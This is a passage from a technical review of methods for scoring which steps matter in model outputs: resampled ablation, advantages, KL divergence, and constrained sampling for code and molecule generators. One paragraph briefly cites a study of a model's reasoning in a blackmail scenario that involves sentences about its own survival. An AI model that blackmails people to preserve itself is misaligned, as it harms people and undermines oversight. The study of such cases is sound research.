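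For comparison, they used an older method, forced answering, which interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it give a final answer immediately, and measures how far the answers have shifted. By this measure, sentences that carry out computations mattered most. Counterfactual importance instead ranked planning and uncertainty management above both computation and fact retrieval. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same questions.

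One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the methods disagree. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading digit 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. Bogdan and Macar note in a summary of the work that alternatives at that position mostly lead to wrong answers. Forced answering does not detect this improvement, because right after sentence 13 the model has a good plan but has not yet calculated anything. It attributes the improvement to the later sentences where the numbers appear, although the plan had made those nearly inevitable.

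A program probably has similar places. Choosing a recursive design over a loop settles much of what follows, even though the lines that implement it look more important. But the evidence comes from ten maths problems, selected because the model was unsure of them, so the ranking of sentence types may not carry over to lines of code.

KL divergence also has drawbacks that a difference in success rates does not. Du and colleagues point out that it has no sign, so it does not distinguish a helpful step from a harmful one. It can also rise when probability only shifts between wrong answers. Suppose that keeping a step gives the right answer 50% of the time, wrong answer X 10% and wrong answer Y 40%, while resampling it gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is 0.42, even though the success rate is the same.

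A small divergence is more informative. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which scores tokens by masking them rather than resampling, uses Pinsker's inequality, under which the probability of any set of answers can change by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, the chance of a correct answer has changed by no more than 0.1.

A more practical problem is that the divergence is infinite for the example program. The program always fails with `range(n)` kept and always passes with the alternative, so the formula contains ln(1/0). Analysts can avoid this by adding a small imaginary count to every answer, which is called smoothing, but the result then depends heavily on the size of that count. Suppose 100 rollouts keep step 2 and all fail, while 60 of the 100 resampled rollouts draw the other bound and those 60 all pass. Adding one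 imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each set gives a divergence of about 4.5. Adding a tenth of each gives about 6.9. The plain difference in failure rates between the same two sets is 1.0 and needs no smoothing.

### Likely steps score low and forced steps score zero

The filter in counterfactual importance corrects for an effect that is easiest to see with advantages. V(s) averages over everything the policy might do next, including the step it actually took. Write p for the probability π(a | s) of that step, and Q̄ for the average Q-value of the alternatives, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. Then

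V(s) = p × Q(s, a) + (1 − p) × Q̄

and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × [Q(s, a) − Q̄]

Du and colleagues, who prove this formula, call the part in square brackets the leave-one-out advantage. It compares the step with its alternatives only, so it is the filtered difference. The ordinary advantage is that difference diluted by all the rollouts in which the policy simply repeated itself. For the example program the numbers are as follows:

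| | Step 1: `total = 0` | Step 2: `range(n)` | Step 3: loop body and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before the step, V | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Failure rate after the step, Q | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability of the step, p | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Failure rate after the alternatives, Q̄ | 0.4 | 0 | no alternatives |
| Filtered difference | 0 | 1.0 | undefined |

Now suppose that the policy wrote `range(n)` 95% of the time. Changing the bound would still repair the program every time, so the filtered difference stays at 1.0, but the advantage drops to 0.05. That is half the smallest effect that Du and colleagues count as consequential, so a method that relies on their cut-off would miss the only faulty line in the program.

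The low score is correct because the program was almost certain to fail before the model had written anything, and the advantage attributes most of that failure to the prompt and the policy's habits. This suits an analyst who wants to know where one run departed from the model's usual course, but the filtered difference is more useful to a programmer who wants to know which line to change. However, filtered differences no longer sum to anything meaningful, and they become noisy just where dilution is worst. When p is 0.95, a hundred rollouts contain about five alternatives. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their filtered score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten, and Du and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer the plain advantage.

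For outcomes between 0 and 1, the formula also limits the size of an advantage to at most 1 − p, so a token that shifts the success rate by 0.2 must have had a probability of 0.8 or less. A low probability does not guarantee a large effect, however. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* analyses a maths solution in which the two tokens it discusses as turning points had probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12, but many rarer tokens had no comparable effect.

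KL scores behave similarly. Because the divergence is convex, mixing exact repeats of the original step into the resampled set reduces the score to at most (1 − p) times its filtered value. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may instead overestimate the effect of sentences that keep coming back in similar form. This cannot happen with exact repeats and unlimited rollouts, but it can with only 100 rollouts, because two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, which makes the estimated divergence positive even if the sentence does nothing.

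When p reaches 1, as it does for step 3, the formula multiplies zero by an undefined term. The advantage is zero, and the filter has no rollouts to keep, however many the analyst samples. Code has many steps like this, such as closing brackets, the colon after a loop header, and the second mention of a variable name.

### Necessary steps that have no advantage

Du and colleagues make the same point with a model that evaluates a Boolean expression, a formula built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". A sufficiently strong model reaches the right answer from every point in its reasoning, so the step that works out a subexpression has zero advantage. The step is still logically necessary, in the sense that a substantively different one might have led to a wrong answer.

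They consider a zero correct because it shows that the step added nothing to what one could already predict about the policy. They add that advantage is most informative on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where outcomes vary and people most want an explanation. This is a good defence of advantage as a measure of choices, but not as a measure of what the finished object needs.

Measuring necessity requires forcing an alternative that the policy might never pick. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer. It replaces one step with a different and preferably wrong one, lets a model continue from there, and requires that neither the replacement nor the continuation repeats the original content. The necessity of the step is 1 minus the average score of the continuations.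 The method uses no second set of rollouts because it assumes that the intact chain always succeeds.

If the analyst takes a working version of the example program and forces a loop body that subtracts each number instead of adding it, the program returns the wrong sum. Step 3 then has a necessity of 1, but its advantage is still 0. Because the forced line is off-policy, the rest of a longer output may reflect how the model continues from an unusual prefix.

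Yu and colleagues used the measure to prune reasoning steps with low necessity. On grade-school problems, this cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. On hard competition problems, the chains barely shrank, from 12.5 steps to 12.3. One weakness is that a second model scores the continuations for coherence and logic as well as for the final answer, so the score combines a measured outcome with a model's ratings. For code, a test suite could replace those ratings.

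### What counts as a different step

The dilution formula counts two steps as the same only if their text is identical. This hardly ever happens in natural language, so the method needs a filter to identify replacements that share the original's meaning. Bogdan and colleagues convert sentences to vectors with a small embedding model and count a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements. About half of the replacements in their data therefore count as different, whether they vary widely in meaning or are nearly all paraphrases.

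Raising the threshold lets paraphrases count as "different", which dilutes the score much as exact repeats do. Lowering it leaves fewer and more unusual rollouts, so the estimate is noisier and less typical of what the policy does. The score also depends on the embedding model. Macar and colleagues also set the threshold at the median but use a different embedding model, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

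Text similarity is a poor measure of whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The strings `range(n)` and `range(n+1)` are nearly identical, and an embedding model would probably give them a similarity above 0.8, so the filter would discard exactly the rollouts that repair the program. The lines `total = 0` and `s = 0` look less alike but do the same thing. If the filter treats them as equivalent, as it should, step 1 has no alternatives left and its filtered score becomes undefined instead of 0. Comparing the syntax after renaming variables consistently, or running both versions, would be more reliable. For molecules, the analyst can compare the structures of the fragments, since one structure can be written as many SMILES strings. Such filters still need testing on code and molecule generators.

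Macar and colleagues show that the definition can greatly affect the results. In their blackmail scenario, ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across types of sentence. Their stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, includes a rollout only if nothing similar to the removed sentence appears anywhere later in it. Under this score, sentences that form a plan stood out as important, while those about the model's own survival had a negligible effect, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. But the stricter condition selects rollouts by what the model wrote afterwards, so the two sets may differ in more than the removed sentence.

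### What counts as the outcome

Du and colleagues use two outcomes: whether the final answer is correct, and whether it matches the original run's answer, right or wrong. They call the advantage measured with the second outcome *self-advantage*. The two scores can differ only when the original answer was wrong, because otherwise the two outcomes are the same event.

If a model has no real chance of solving a problem and picks one of ten wrong answers in its last sentence, that sentence has a large self-advantage because it settled which answer the model gave. Its advantage for correctness is zero because the model was going to be wrong anyway. This seems to be common. Across the responses that Du and colleagues analysed, 7,563 steps were consequential for matching the original answer, but only 3,600 were consequential for correctness. In incorrect responses, the type of step that most often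 had a large self-advantage was the statement of the final answer, so the earlier steps had often not led to that answer.

For a failed program, the analyst must likewise choose whether to explain why it failed or why it failed in this particular way. Matching the original could mean failing any test, failing the same tests or returning the same wrong value. These definitions agree in the example program, because both failing versions behave identically, but they will differ in a longer program. A step that changes a crash into a wrong answer will then matter under one definition and not under another.

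For molecules, the analyst must also choose what to compare, because the policy will rarely build exactly the same molecule twice. Comparing a numerical property, such as a predicted binding score, avoids this problem. The advantage is then the difference between average scores, whereas KL divergence requires the analyst to sort the scores into bins. However, averages can hide a change in spread, so a step that makes half of the molecules much better and half much worse can have an advantage of zero.

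Binary decisions are the simplest case. Macar and colleagues asked a model whether to interview a job candidate and measured how the probability of "yes" changed after each sentence of its reasoning, using the signed difference here instead of KL divergence. Unusually, they sampled 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a résumé, took one rollout from each sentence, and averaged over clusters of similar sentences. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no". Such an average shows how a kind of step affects the decision across many runs, but shows little about its effect in any single run.

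### Which steps turn out to matter, and whether a reader can spot them

Du and colleagues made the largest of these measurements. They took 30 problems from each of six maths benchmarks, generated ten responses per problem with each of three sizes of Qwen3, and sampled 50 rollouts at every step. They also ran the smallest model in its "thinking" mode on three of the benchmarks. A step counted as consequential if it changed the self-match rate by more than 0.1, and they used changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding jumps in a series, to separate real changes from noise.

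Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps for the smallest model in its ordinary mode and about 0.5% in thinking mode. Easier benchmarks had fewer responses with any consequential step. Thinking mode raised the share of responses that were more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%, and moving from the smallest model to the largest raised it from 25% to 39%. Because the advantages of a response's steps add up to the difference between its starting value and its final outcome, there is less for this kind of explanation to attribute to individual steps when the model is better.

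A hint in the prompt had the same effect. The smallest model, in thinking mode, judged 100 accounts of personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, so the answer was mostly settled before the model began writing out its reasoning.

In ordinary mode, the steps most often consequential in correct responses were expressions of doubt and self-checks. In thinking mode, they were computation and expressions of doubt. The result for doubt agrees with the findings of Bogdan and colleagues, but the high rank of computation does not. Dilution cannot explain the disagreement. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampled computation sentences tend to resemble the original, so dilution should lower computation's advantage. The disagreement could come from either the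 different models or the different step sizes used in the two studies.

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it would help to be able to pick out the important steps by reading the text. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 0.02 here, and a perfect judge would score about 0.6 because the labels are noisy. The best judge without special training scored 0.065. Models that the researchers trained on measured values scored 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect responses, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. The higher scores on incorrect responses may come partly from an easy cue, since the consequential step is so often the one that states the final answer.

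Nikankin and colleagues found a similar result when they defined a step's importance by whether it can be deleted. A strong language model given the full reasoning classified steps correctly at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers given the generating model's internal activations reached at least 80%, although the labels came from a search guided by that same model's gradients, which may have favoured these classifiers. For all ten combinations of model and problem set, a search that deleted steps in the order ranked by the language model left more steps than one that deleted them in random order. The random search had some advantage because it could try every step, but the language model's ranking evidently helped little.

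For failed outputs, a trained critic may still help decide where to sample first. Among the 0.5% of steps that Du and colleagues' stronger critics rated highest in incorrect responses, 55% to 60% were consequential. In correct responses the figure was only 8% to 16%, so explaining why a program worked still largely requires resampling it.

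## Keeping regenerated programs and molecules valid

Resampling keeps the prefix and generates later steps that fit the new choice, but the output can still be invalid. If a model writes invalid code 10% of the time, its resampled programs will also be invalid 10% of the time on average, though the rate after a particular prefix can be much higher or lower. Resampling can also change the output's length, and a rollout that reaches the token limit before closing its last bracket is invalid even if it has no other errors.

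How often a model's output is invalid depends on the model and on how randomly it samples. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ROCODE*, ran CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, on 164 handwritten Python tasks. When the model always took its most likely token, 80.5% of its programs compiled. Only 67.9% did at a temperature of 0.8, which gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Resampling needs randomness, so an analyst can't avoid these failures by always taking the most likely token. Larger models seldom get the syntax wrong. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, didn't use a grammar to constrain Llama 3 70B because it already wrote grammatical Python reliably, although its programs could still crash when run. For molecules, Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental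 to chemical language models*, reports that models trained on SMILES strings produced valid strings 90.2% of the time on average.

### Masks, grammars and string formats

The usual remedy is a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden step to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a generator that builds molecules atom by atom. At each step, the policy chooses whether to add an atom, modify an existing one or stop, then where to connect, then what kind of bond to make. The mask removes any choice that would give an atom too many bonds, so every finished molecule obeys the valence rules.

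They distinguish this kind of validity from plausibility, since a graph can obey every valence rule and still describe an unstable or unrealistic compound. To favour realistic molecules, they pretrain on ChEMBL, a large database of known compounds. Resampling with a valence mask alone can therefore still produce unrealistic molecules.

Generators that follow synthesis routes have stricter masks, since every choice must come from a fixed library. Kim and colleagues give 105 reactions and 200,000 building blocks as a typical size. Every molecule then comes with a synthesis route, but a step's score depends on what the library contains. If the library lacks the one fragment that would have worked better, the observed fragment looks better than it is. Kim and colleagues' own generator writes SMILES strings and learns during training to avoid molecules that no known route can make. More than 95%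 of its output is synthesizable, but an analyst still has to deal with the other few per cent.

For code, a parser can follow the text as the model writes it and mask any token that would make a grammatical program impossible to complete. This enforces only the rules in the grammar, and a standard Python grammar accepts a line that uses an undefined variable. In chemistry, a large share of grammatical strings can still be invalid. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, used Llama-3.1-8B to write SMILES strings under grammars for three classes of molecules. RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, rejected about 30% of the strings that the masked model produced. They also point out that a masked model may never finish, for instance if it keeps opening brackets, each of which the grammar allows.

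Another approach is to choose a format in which every sequence is valid. *Recent advances in the self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES) library* explains that many strings of SMILES symbols break the notation's rules. SELFIES is an alternative notation in which every string decodes to a molecule. Its decoder applies the rules as it reads the tokens in order, reinterpreting or skipping any that would break them. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* describes two side effects: the same token can mean different things in different contexts, and the token after one that opens a ring or a branch stands for a number.

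If an analyst deletes or swaps one SELFIES token, the result is always a molecule, but the decoder may interpret the later tokens differently, which can change much more than one fragment. Resampling is less affected because the policy generates a new continuation anyway. A token that the decoder skips adds nothing to the molecule but still counts as a step, and it can have a nonzero advantage if it alters what the policy generates next.

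SELFIES also changes which molecules a model generates. Skinnider trained models on the same compounds in both notations. The SELFIES models produced only valid molecules, but the SMILES models' output resembled the training compounds more closely. SELFIES output had too few aromatic rings, such as benzene, and too many aliphatic ones, such as cyclohexane. Skinnider then loosened the decoder's rules, first letting carbon form five bonds instead of four and then removing the bond limits altogether. Each change let some invalid molecules through, but the valid ones matched the training data better than before. This is good evidence that the decoder's forced corrections cause much of the bias.

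*PROFIS*, another generator, shows similar artefacts with SELFIES, including strained or oversized rings and long alkane chains. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, by Tao, Tang and colleagues, reports that general-purpose language models also do worse with SELFIES than with SMILES. The paper therefore has the model generate SMILES and repairs invalid strings using SELFIES. Repair is a drawback for explanation because the analyst then scores a molecule that the policy didn't generate.

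### How a mask shifts the choice

A mask checks whether a valid ending exists after each candidate step, but not how likely the policy is to reach one. Suppose the policy gives two allowed tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. After A it finishes with a valid program 90% of the time, and after B only 10% of the time. Both tokens pass the check, so the mask leaves them at 0.5 each. But if the analyst lets the policy write freely and keeps only the valid programs, 90% of those will have A at this step.

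The general formula for this exact conditioning appears in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026). Write h(s) for the probability that the policy, continuing freely from prefix s, ends with a valid output. Then

P(a | s, valid) = π(a | s) × h(s ∘ a) / h(s)

In the example, h(s) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so A gets 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. That paper calls h the survival probability, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls it expected future grammaticality.

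The shift carries over into the scores. Let 80% of the valid programs with A pass their tests, and 20% of those with B, and assume that masks on later tokens don't alter these rates. The advantage of A then depends heavily on the sampling scheme:

| Sampling scheme | Chance of A | Pass rate before the step | Pass rate after A | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, invalid programs count as failures | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
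| Local mask | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Exact conditioning on validity | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Exact conditioning makes A look unimportant because nearly every valid program contains it. This is the dilution effect from the previous section. The filtered difference compares A only with B, and it is 0.6 under both constrained schemes. With three or more options, this difference would shift too, because a mask also changes the mix of alternatives.

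Each of the three rows is correct for a different system, and the analyst should use the row for the system that produced the output. If a mask was on during the original run, it is part of the policy and belongs in both sets of rollouts. This is clearest for molecule generators that were trained with the mask in place. It also holds for *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains a language model by reinforcement learning on grammar-masked output, so the masked process is the policy. If the original run had no mask, adding one for the analysis explains a different system from the one that produced the output. Some serving systems make it hard to check which case applies. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) separates the same two distributions, masked and exact, for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation.

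The distortion can grow with length. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts 17 five-digit binary strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that picks each digit by a fair coin flip gives them all the same probability, so under exact conditioning each should come up 1 time in 17. Under a mask, the first digit is 0 half of the time and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes up half of the time.

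### Sampling only valid outputs without the distortion

The simplest exact method, called rejection sampling, is to sample without a mask and discard invalid outputs. It requires many draws when valid outputs are rare. In the molecule experiment by Parys and colleagues, collecting 100 molecules that satisfied the grammar took 793 draws on average.

CARS, the paper's own method, needs only 183. It also samples without constraints and discards invalid outputs, but it records invalid beginnings so that later draws can't repeat them. For example, if a grammar allows sums such as 1+0+1 and the model writes 0++, an older adaptive method rules out only that beginning, which removes 0.09 of the total probability in the paper's example. CARS also rules out every other token that the grammar forbade along the way, such as a plus sign at the start, and removes 0.63. The accepted outputs still follow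 the exact distribution.

CARS seems well suited to resampled ablation, which draws many rollouts from the same prefix. It stores dead ends in a tree of prefixes, and what it records below a prefix doesn't depend on how the model reached that prefix. An analyst could therefore probably use a single tree for all the steps of an output. CARS works poorly when an output can only break a rule late, because each failure then reveals little about the others. When the task was to write SQLite test scripts with the grammar in the prompt, none of the exact methods got 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

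The choice between masked and exact sampling also affects outcomes. On 1,034 database questions, the masked model's queries returned the right result 52.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for rejection sampling and 57.8% for CARS. This five-point gap is half the smallest step effect that Du and colleagues count as consequential, so the result of a careless switch between the two methods could be mistaken for a modest step effect.

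An analyst who already has masked rollouts can reweight them. Loula and colleagues weight each output by the product, over all its steps, of the total probability the model gave the allowed tokens before masking. In the binary example, the first digit is free, so its factor is 1. After a 0, each of the four remaining steps allows only one of two equally likely digits, so 00000 has a weight of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Every other string has a weight of 1. Multiplying the masked probabilities by these weights gives 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 00000 and leaves each of the others at 1/32, so all 17 strings are equal again.

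In their experiments, this correction raised accuracy on database queries from 0.559 to 0.597 and the average drug-likeness of generated molecules (QED, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.189 to 0.228. It made no significant difference on a planning task, and they judge the bias from masking to be fairly modest in such domains. Reweighting works poorly when the masked and exact distributions are far apart, because a few outputs then carry nearly all the weight.

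Other methods try to correct the mask itself. Park and colleagues named this goal grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their method, ASAp, records the invalid sequences it has generated and subtracts their probability from later draws, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains. It works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slowly if there are many. Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for one sample on a full SQL grammar.

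They instead trained a small model to predict h from the parser's state and the candidate token, using 1,000 free completions labelled valid or invalid. On 14 small grammars for bit-vector formulas, this brought the output four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence. On one of the SQL queries, plain masking was closer. The correction is only an estimate, so some bias will remain. But resampled ablation already produces the training data it needs. An analyst with a hundred free rollouts from a prefix can also estimate h at that prefix without a model, as the share of rollouts that are valid.

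### When discarding invalid outputs reverses the result

Discarding gives the right distribution of valid outputs, but it can mislead when the analyst compares two sets of rollouts. Suppose an analyst samples 100 programs with a step kept and 100 with it resampled. The counts are invented, and sampling noise is ignored:

| | Step kept | Step resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Do not parse | 0 | 30 |
| Parse but fail the tests | 60 | 35 |
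| Pass the tests | 40 | 35 |
| Pass rate among all programs | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pass rate among valid programs | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Keeping the step looks slightly helpful among all programs, with a difference of +0.05, but harmful among valid programs, at −0.10. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the step's main benefit here is preventing syntax errors, and discarding the programs with syntax errors removes that benefit from the comparison.

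The programs that parse are also a selected group. The alternatives to the step may include an ambitious design that often fails to parse but usually passes when it does. The valid programs then under-represent that design, and their pass rate of 0.50 isn't what the analyst would see if all 100 had parsed. If someone repaired the 30 broken programs, the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65.

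For each set, it is safer to report both the share of valid outputs and the success rate among them. Their product is the overall rate, which is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 for the resampled set and 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40 for the other. A reader can then see that the step improves validity, but that valid programs succeed more often without it. If the real system retries until its output parses, the valid-only comparison is the relevant one, because its users never see the failures.

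*Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compares two notations for molecules, and the result depends on how invalid predictions are counted. DeepSMILES is a variant of SMILES with simpler rules for rings and branches. The task was to predict a missing fragment, which was scored by its similarity to the true one. Among valid predictions, the average scores were nearly the same, at 0.67 for SMILES and 0.66 for DeepSMILES. But 54.2% of the DeepSMILES predictions were valid, against 43.5% for SMILES. If invalid predictions count as zero, the averages fall to about 0.29 for SMILES and 0.36 for DeepSMILES. The paper warns that scoring only the valid predictions misses the main effect.

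The convention of counting invalid molecules as zero can be misleading. Zero is the worst possible score on a scale such as QED, but it might be an unremarkable value for a docking energy, where lower is better. Reporting the share of valid molecules separately avoids assigning made-up property values to the invalid ones.

Skinnider makes a good case for discarding invalid SMILES strings when the goal is to produce molecules. Invalid strings tend to have low probability under the model, so removing them also removes poor samples. The check is also fast, since RDKit can parse a million strings in about seven and a half minutes on one processor. But discarding can distort a comparison between two sets of rollouts, because it may remove 5% of one set and 30% of the other. The same caution applies to Counterfactual Masking, whose fragment database often produced no valid replacement.

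### Fragments that return in a different order

A policy can build the same molecule in many orders, which raises a difficulty, separate from validity, that program text mostly avoids. The generators that Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, called generative flow networks or GFlowNets, can be pictured as water running through a network of pipes from an empty start to every possible molecule. The amount that arrives at each molecule equals its reward, and at each junction the policy picks an action with probability proportional to the flow through it. Kim and colleagues state the resulting guarantee that a molecule's probability, summed over all the ways of building it, is proportional to its reward. This holds exactly only if training succeeds completely.

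A small invented example shows what this does to a step's score. A generator attaches two of three fragments, A, B and C, to a core, each at its own position. The molecule with A and B has a reward of 6, the one with A and C has 3, and the one with B and C has 1. Each can be built in two orders, and the flow divides equally between them. The policy then behaves as follows:

| First step | Probability | Finished molecule | Average reward |
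|---|---|---|---|
| Attach A | 0.45 | AB two times in three, otherwise AC | 5.00 |
| Attach B | 0.35 | AB six times in seven, otherwise BC | 5.29 |
| Attach C | 0.20 | AC three times in four, otherwise BC | 2.50 |

Suppose the observed run attached A and then B. The average reward before the first step is 4.6, so attaching A has an advantage of 0.4. Excluding the rollouts that also attach A first raises the difference to about 0.73. Yet molecules that contain A have an average reward of 5, while the only molecule without it has a reward of 1, a difference of 4.

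The gap arises because the policy usually adds A later. Among the rollouts that start with B or C, 82% attach A at the second step. These rollouts pass the filter because their first step is different, but most of the finished molecules still contain the fragment the analyst meant to remove. Resampled text has a related problem, discussed in the section on regeneration, but in a GFlowNet this behavior is part of the design. A well-trained policy favors high-reward molecules from any starting point, so the more a fragment raises the reward, the more reliably the policy adds it back.

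The score also depends on the order in which the fragments are attached. If the generator had attached B first and A second, A's advantage would have been about 0.71 instead of 0.40, although the molecule is the same. An analyst who wants a single value per fragment could average over the possible construction orders, which gives about 0.56 for A. GFlowNets make this practical because their training uses a backward policy, a rule that takes a finished molecule apart step by step, and reversing those steps gives a way to build it. But to find out whether molecules with A score better, it is simpler to compare finished molecules that contain A with those that don't.

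Strings are easier for GFlowNets to handle because a given string can only be built from left to right, though one molecule still has many SMILES strings.

### What the SynFlowNet study tested

Few studies have tried to explain the choices of a molecule generator. One of them, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026), examines SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that assembles molecules from purchasable compounds through documented reactions and was trained with QED as its reward. The paper uses the usual tools, which differ greatly from a resampled ablation.

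They used gradients inside the network to measure saliency, meaning how strongly each atom influences a decision. They did this only for the stop action, because the whole molecule is present at that point. The result indicates which atoms affected the decision to stop. It does little to explain why the generator had added those atoms, which they list as a limitation.

They then edited the most salient parts of finished molecules. A program tried six fixed chemical substitutions, such as replacing a chlorine atom with bromine, and calculated QED before and after. QED rose by 0.015 and 0.051 in the two examples they report. Both gains are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and because the procedure keeps the best edit for each part, we would expect a small gain even from edits in arbitrary places. The study has no comparison with randomly chosen parts, which could show whether targeting salient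 parts helped. No one can recheck the two values, because the trained network no longer exists.

Even with a random control, the edits would provide evidence only about finished molecules. Changing one group and leaving the rest alone is a reasonable way to study QED, but it doesn't involve the policy. A S and colleagues never re-ran the generation, and they say they make no claim about controlling it. To learn what an early choice of building block contributed, someone would have to return to that step, resample the choice from SynFlowNet, and compare the finished molecules.

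The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read chemical properties from the network's internal activations, and the probes did well. In the most useful part of the study, a control, they repeated the test on a network of the same design with random weights, and the probes did almost as well on every property. For QED, the probe explained 58.6% of the variation with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. The probes had mostly detected information that the molecular graph supplies to any network of that design.

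In a generator with strict action masks, some steps may matter simply because they change which actions the rules allow afterwards. For example, attaching a compound with no remaining reactive site ends the construction under any policy. A resampling study could test for this by repeating the measurement with a policy that picks among the allowed actions at random. If a step has a similar effect under the random policy, the rules probably explain the effect better than anything the model learned.

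Running the rollouts should be feasible, since bin Javaid and colleagues already sample a group of completions from each starting structure during training. They score each completion against its group's average, which is close to computing an advantage for the whole completion. They use group averages because starting structures differ greatly in difficulty, so an average over all structures would reward easy starts instead of good decisions. On their hardest task, the method scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 for a version that used one overall average. For the same reason, it is better to compare rollouts from the same partial molecule when explaining a step.

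### Branching and rollback in code

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) lets users perform the basic operation on code by hand. A user clicks on a token in a generated program, picks one of the model's other candidates or types a replacement, and has the model continue from there. The tool draws the results as a tree of branches. In one demonstration, replacing `return` with `print` in a sorting function starts a new branch.

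TokenScope also uses a parser to group tokens into expressions, statements, lines or blocks, which gives analysts a practical way to choose steps they can remove whole. However, Esmaeili and Fard don't report running tests on the branches or measuring any effects. A single continuation per branch shows one possible outcome but not how often it would occur. Text typed by the user may also be off-policy.

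ROCODE, by Jiang and colleagues, does run its programs, but it was built to repair code while the model writes it. After every statement, a compiler checks the program so far. If the compiler reports an error, the system goes back to the location reported. If the same error recurs, it goes back further, to the statement containing the token the model was most uncertain about. It then regenerates the code with a penalty on the tokens that led to the error.

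A comparison of rollback rules on the 164 Python tasks provides some indirect evidence about where errors begin:

| Variant | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|
| Full system | 57.3% |
| Always return to the statement with the reported error | 51.2% |
| Full system without the penalty | 50.7% |
| Always start again from the beginning | 50.6% |
| Always return to the most uncertain statement | 49.4% |
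| Return to the most uncertain token and forbid it | 47.5% |

Returning to the statement where the compiler reports the error did barely better than starting over with the same token budget. The gain would probably be larger if that statement were usually the cause, so the fault often seems to lie earlier. Using the model's uncertainty alone to choose where to return worked no better. These are success rates for a repair method, though, and they don't measure the effect of any particular statement. The penalty also takes the regenerated code off-policy. It adds nearly seven points, which helps someone who wants working code, but an analyst who used it would overestimate how often the model corrects itself.

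In more recent work, Loula and colleagues extend several partial Python programs line by line, run the complete statements on a test case, drop the programs that crash and copy the promising ones. With Llama 3 70B on data-science tasks, this raised accuracy from 0.213 to 0.407. They use the test results to steer generation and don't report which kinds of lines accounted for the improvement, but their system has the components that an attribution study needs.

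Running partial programs can also save compute in such a study. If the first ten lines of a script crash on the test input, no later line can prevent the crash, so the analyst can stop that rollout early. This introduces no bias as long as the abandoned rollout still counts as a failure.

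## Choosing sampling settings and the number of rollouts

Every score described so far is an average over what the policy would generate next. The average depends on the sampling settings, which are part of the policy, and the analyst must estimate it from a limited number of rollouts.

### Temperature, truncation and greedy runs

A language model computes a probability for each token, and the sampler usually adjusts these probabilities before drawing one. *Temperature* (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 changes nothing, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. At T = 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *Top-p truncation* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest.

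In the example program, the policy writes the faulty bound `range(n)` with probability 0.4. If we treat the bound as a single choice, the settings change its score for failure as follows:

| Setting | Chance of `range(n)` | Advantage of `range(n)` |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.5 | 0 | the policy never writes it |
| Greedy | 0 | the policy never writes it |

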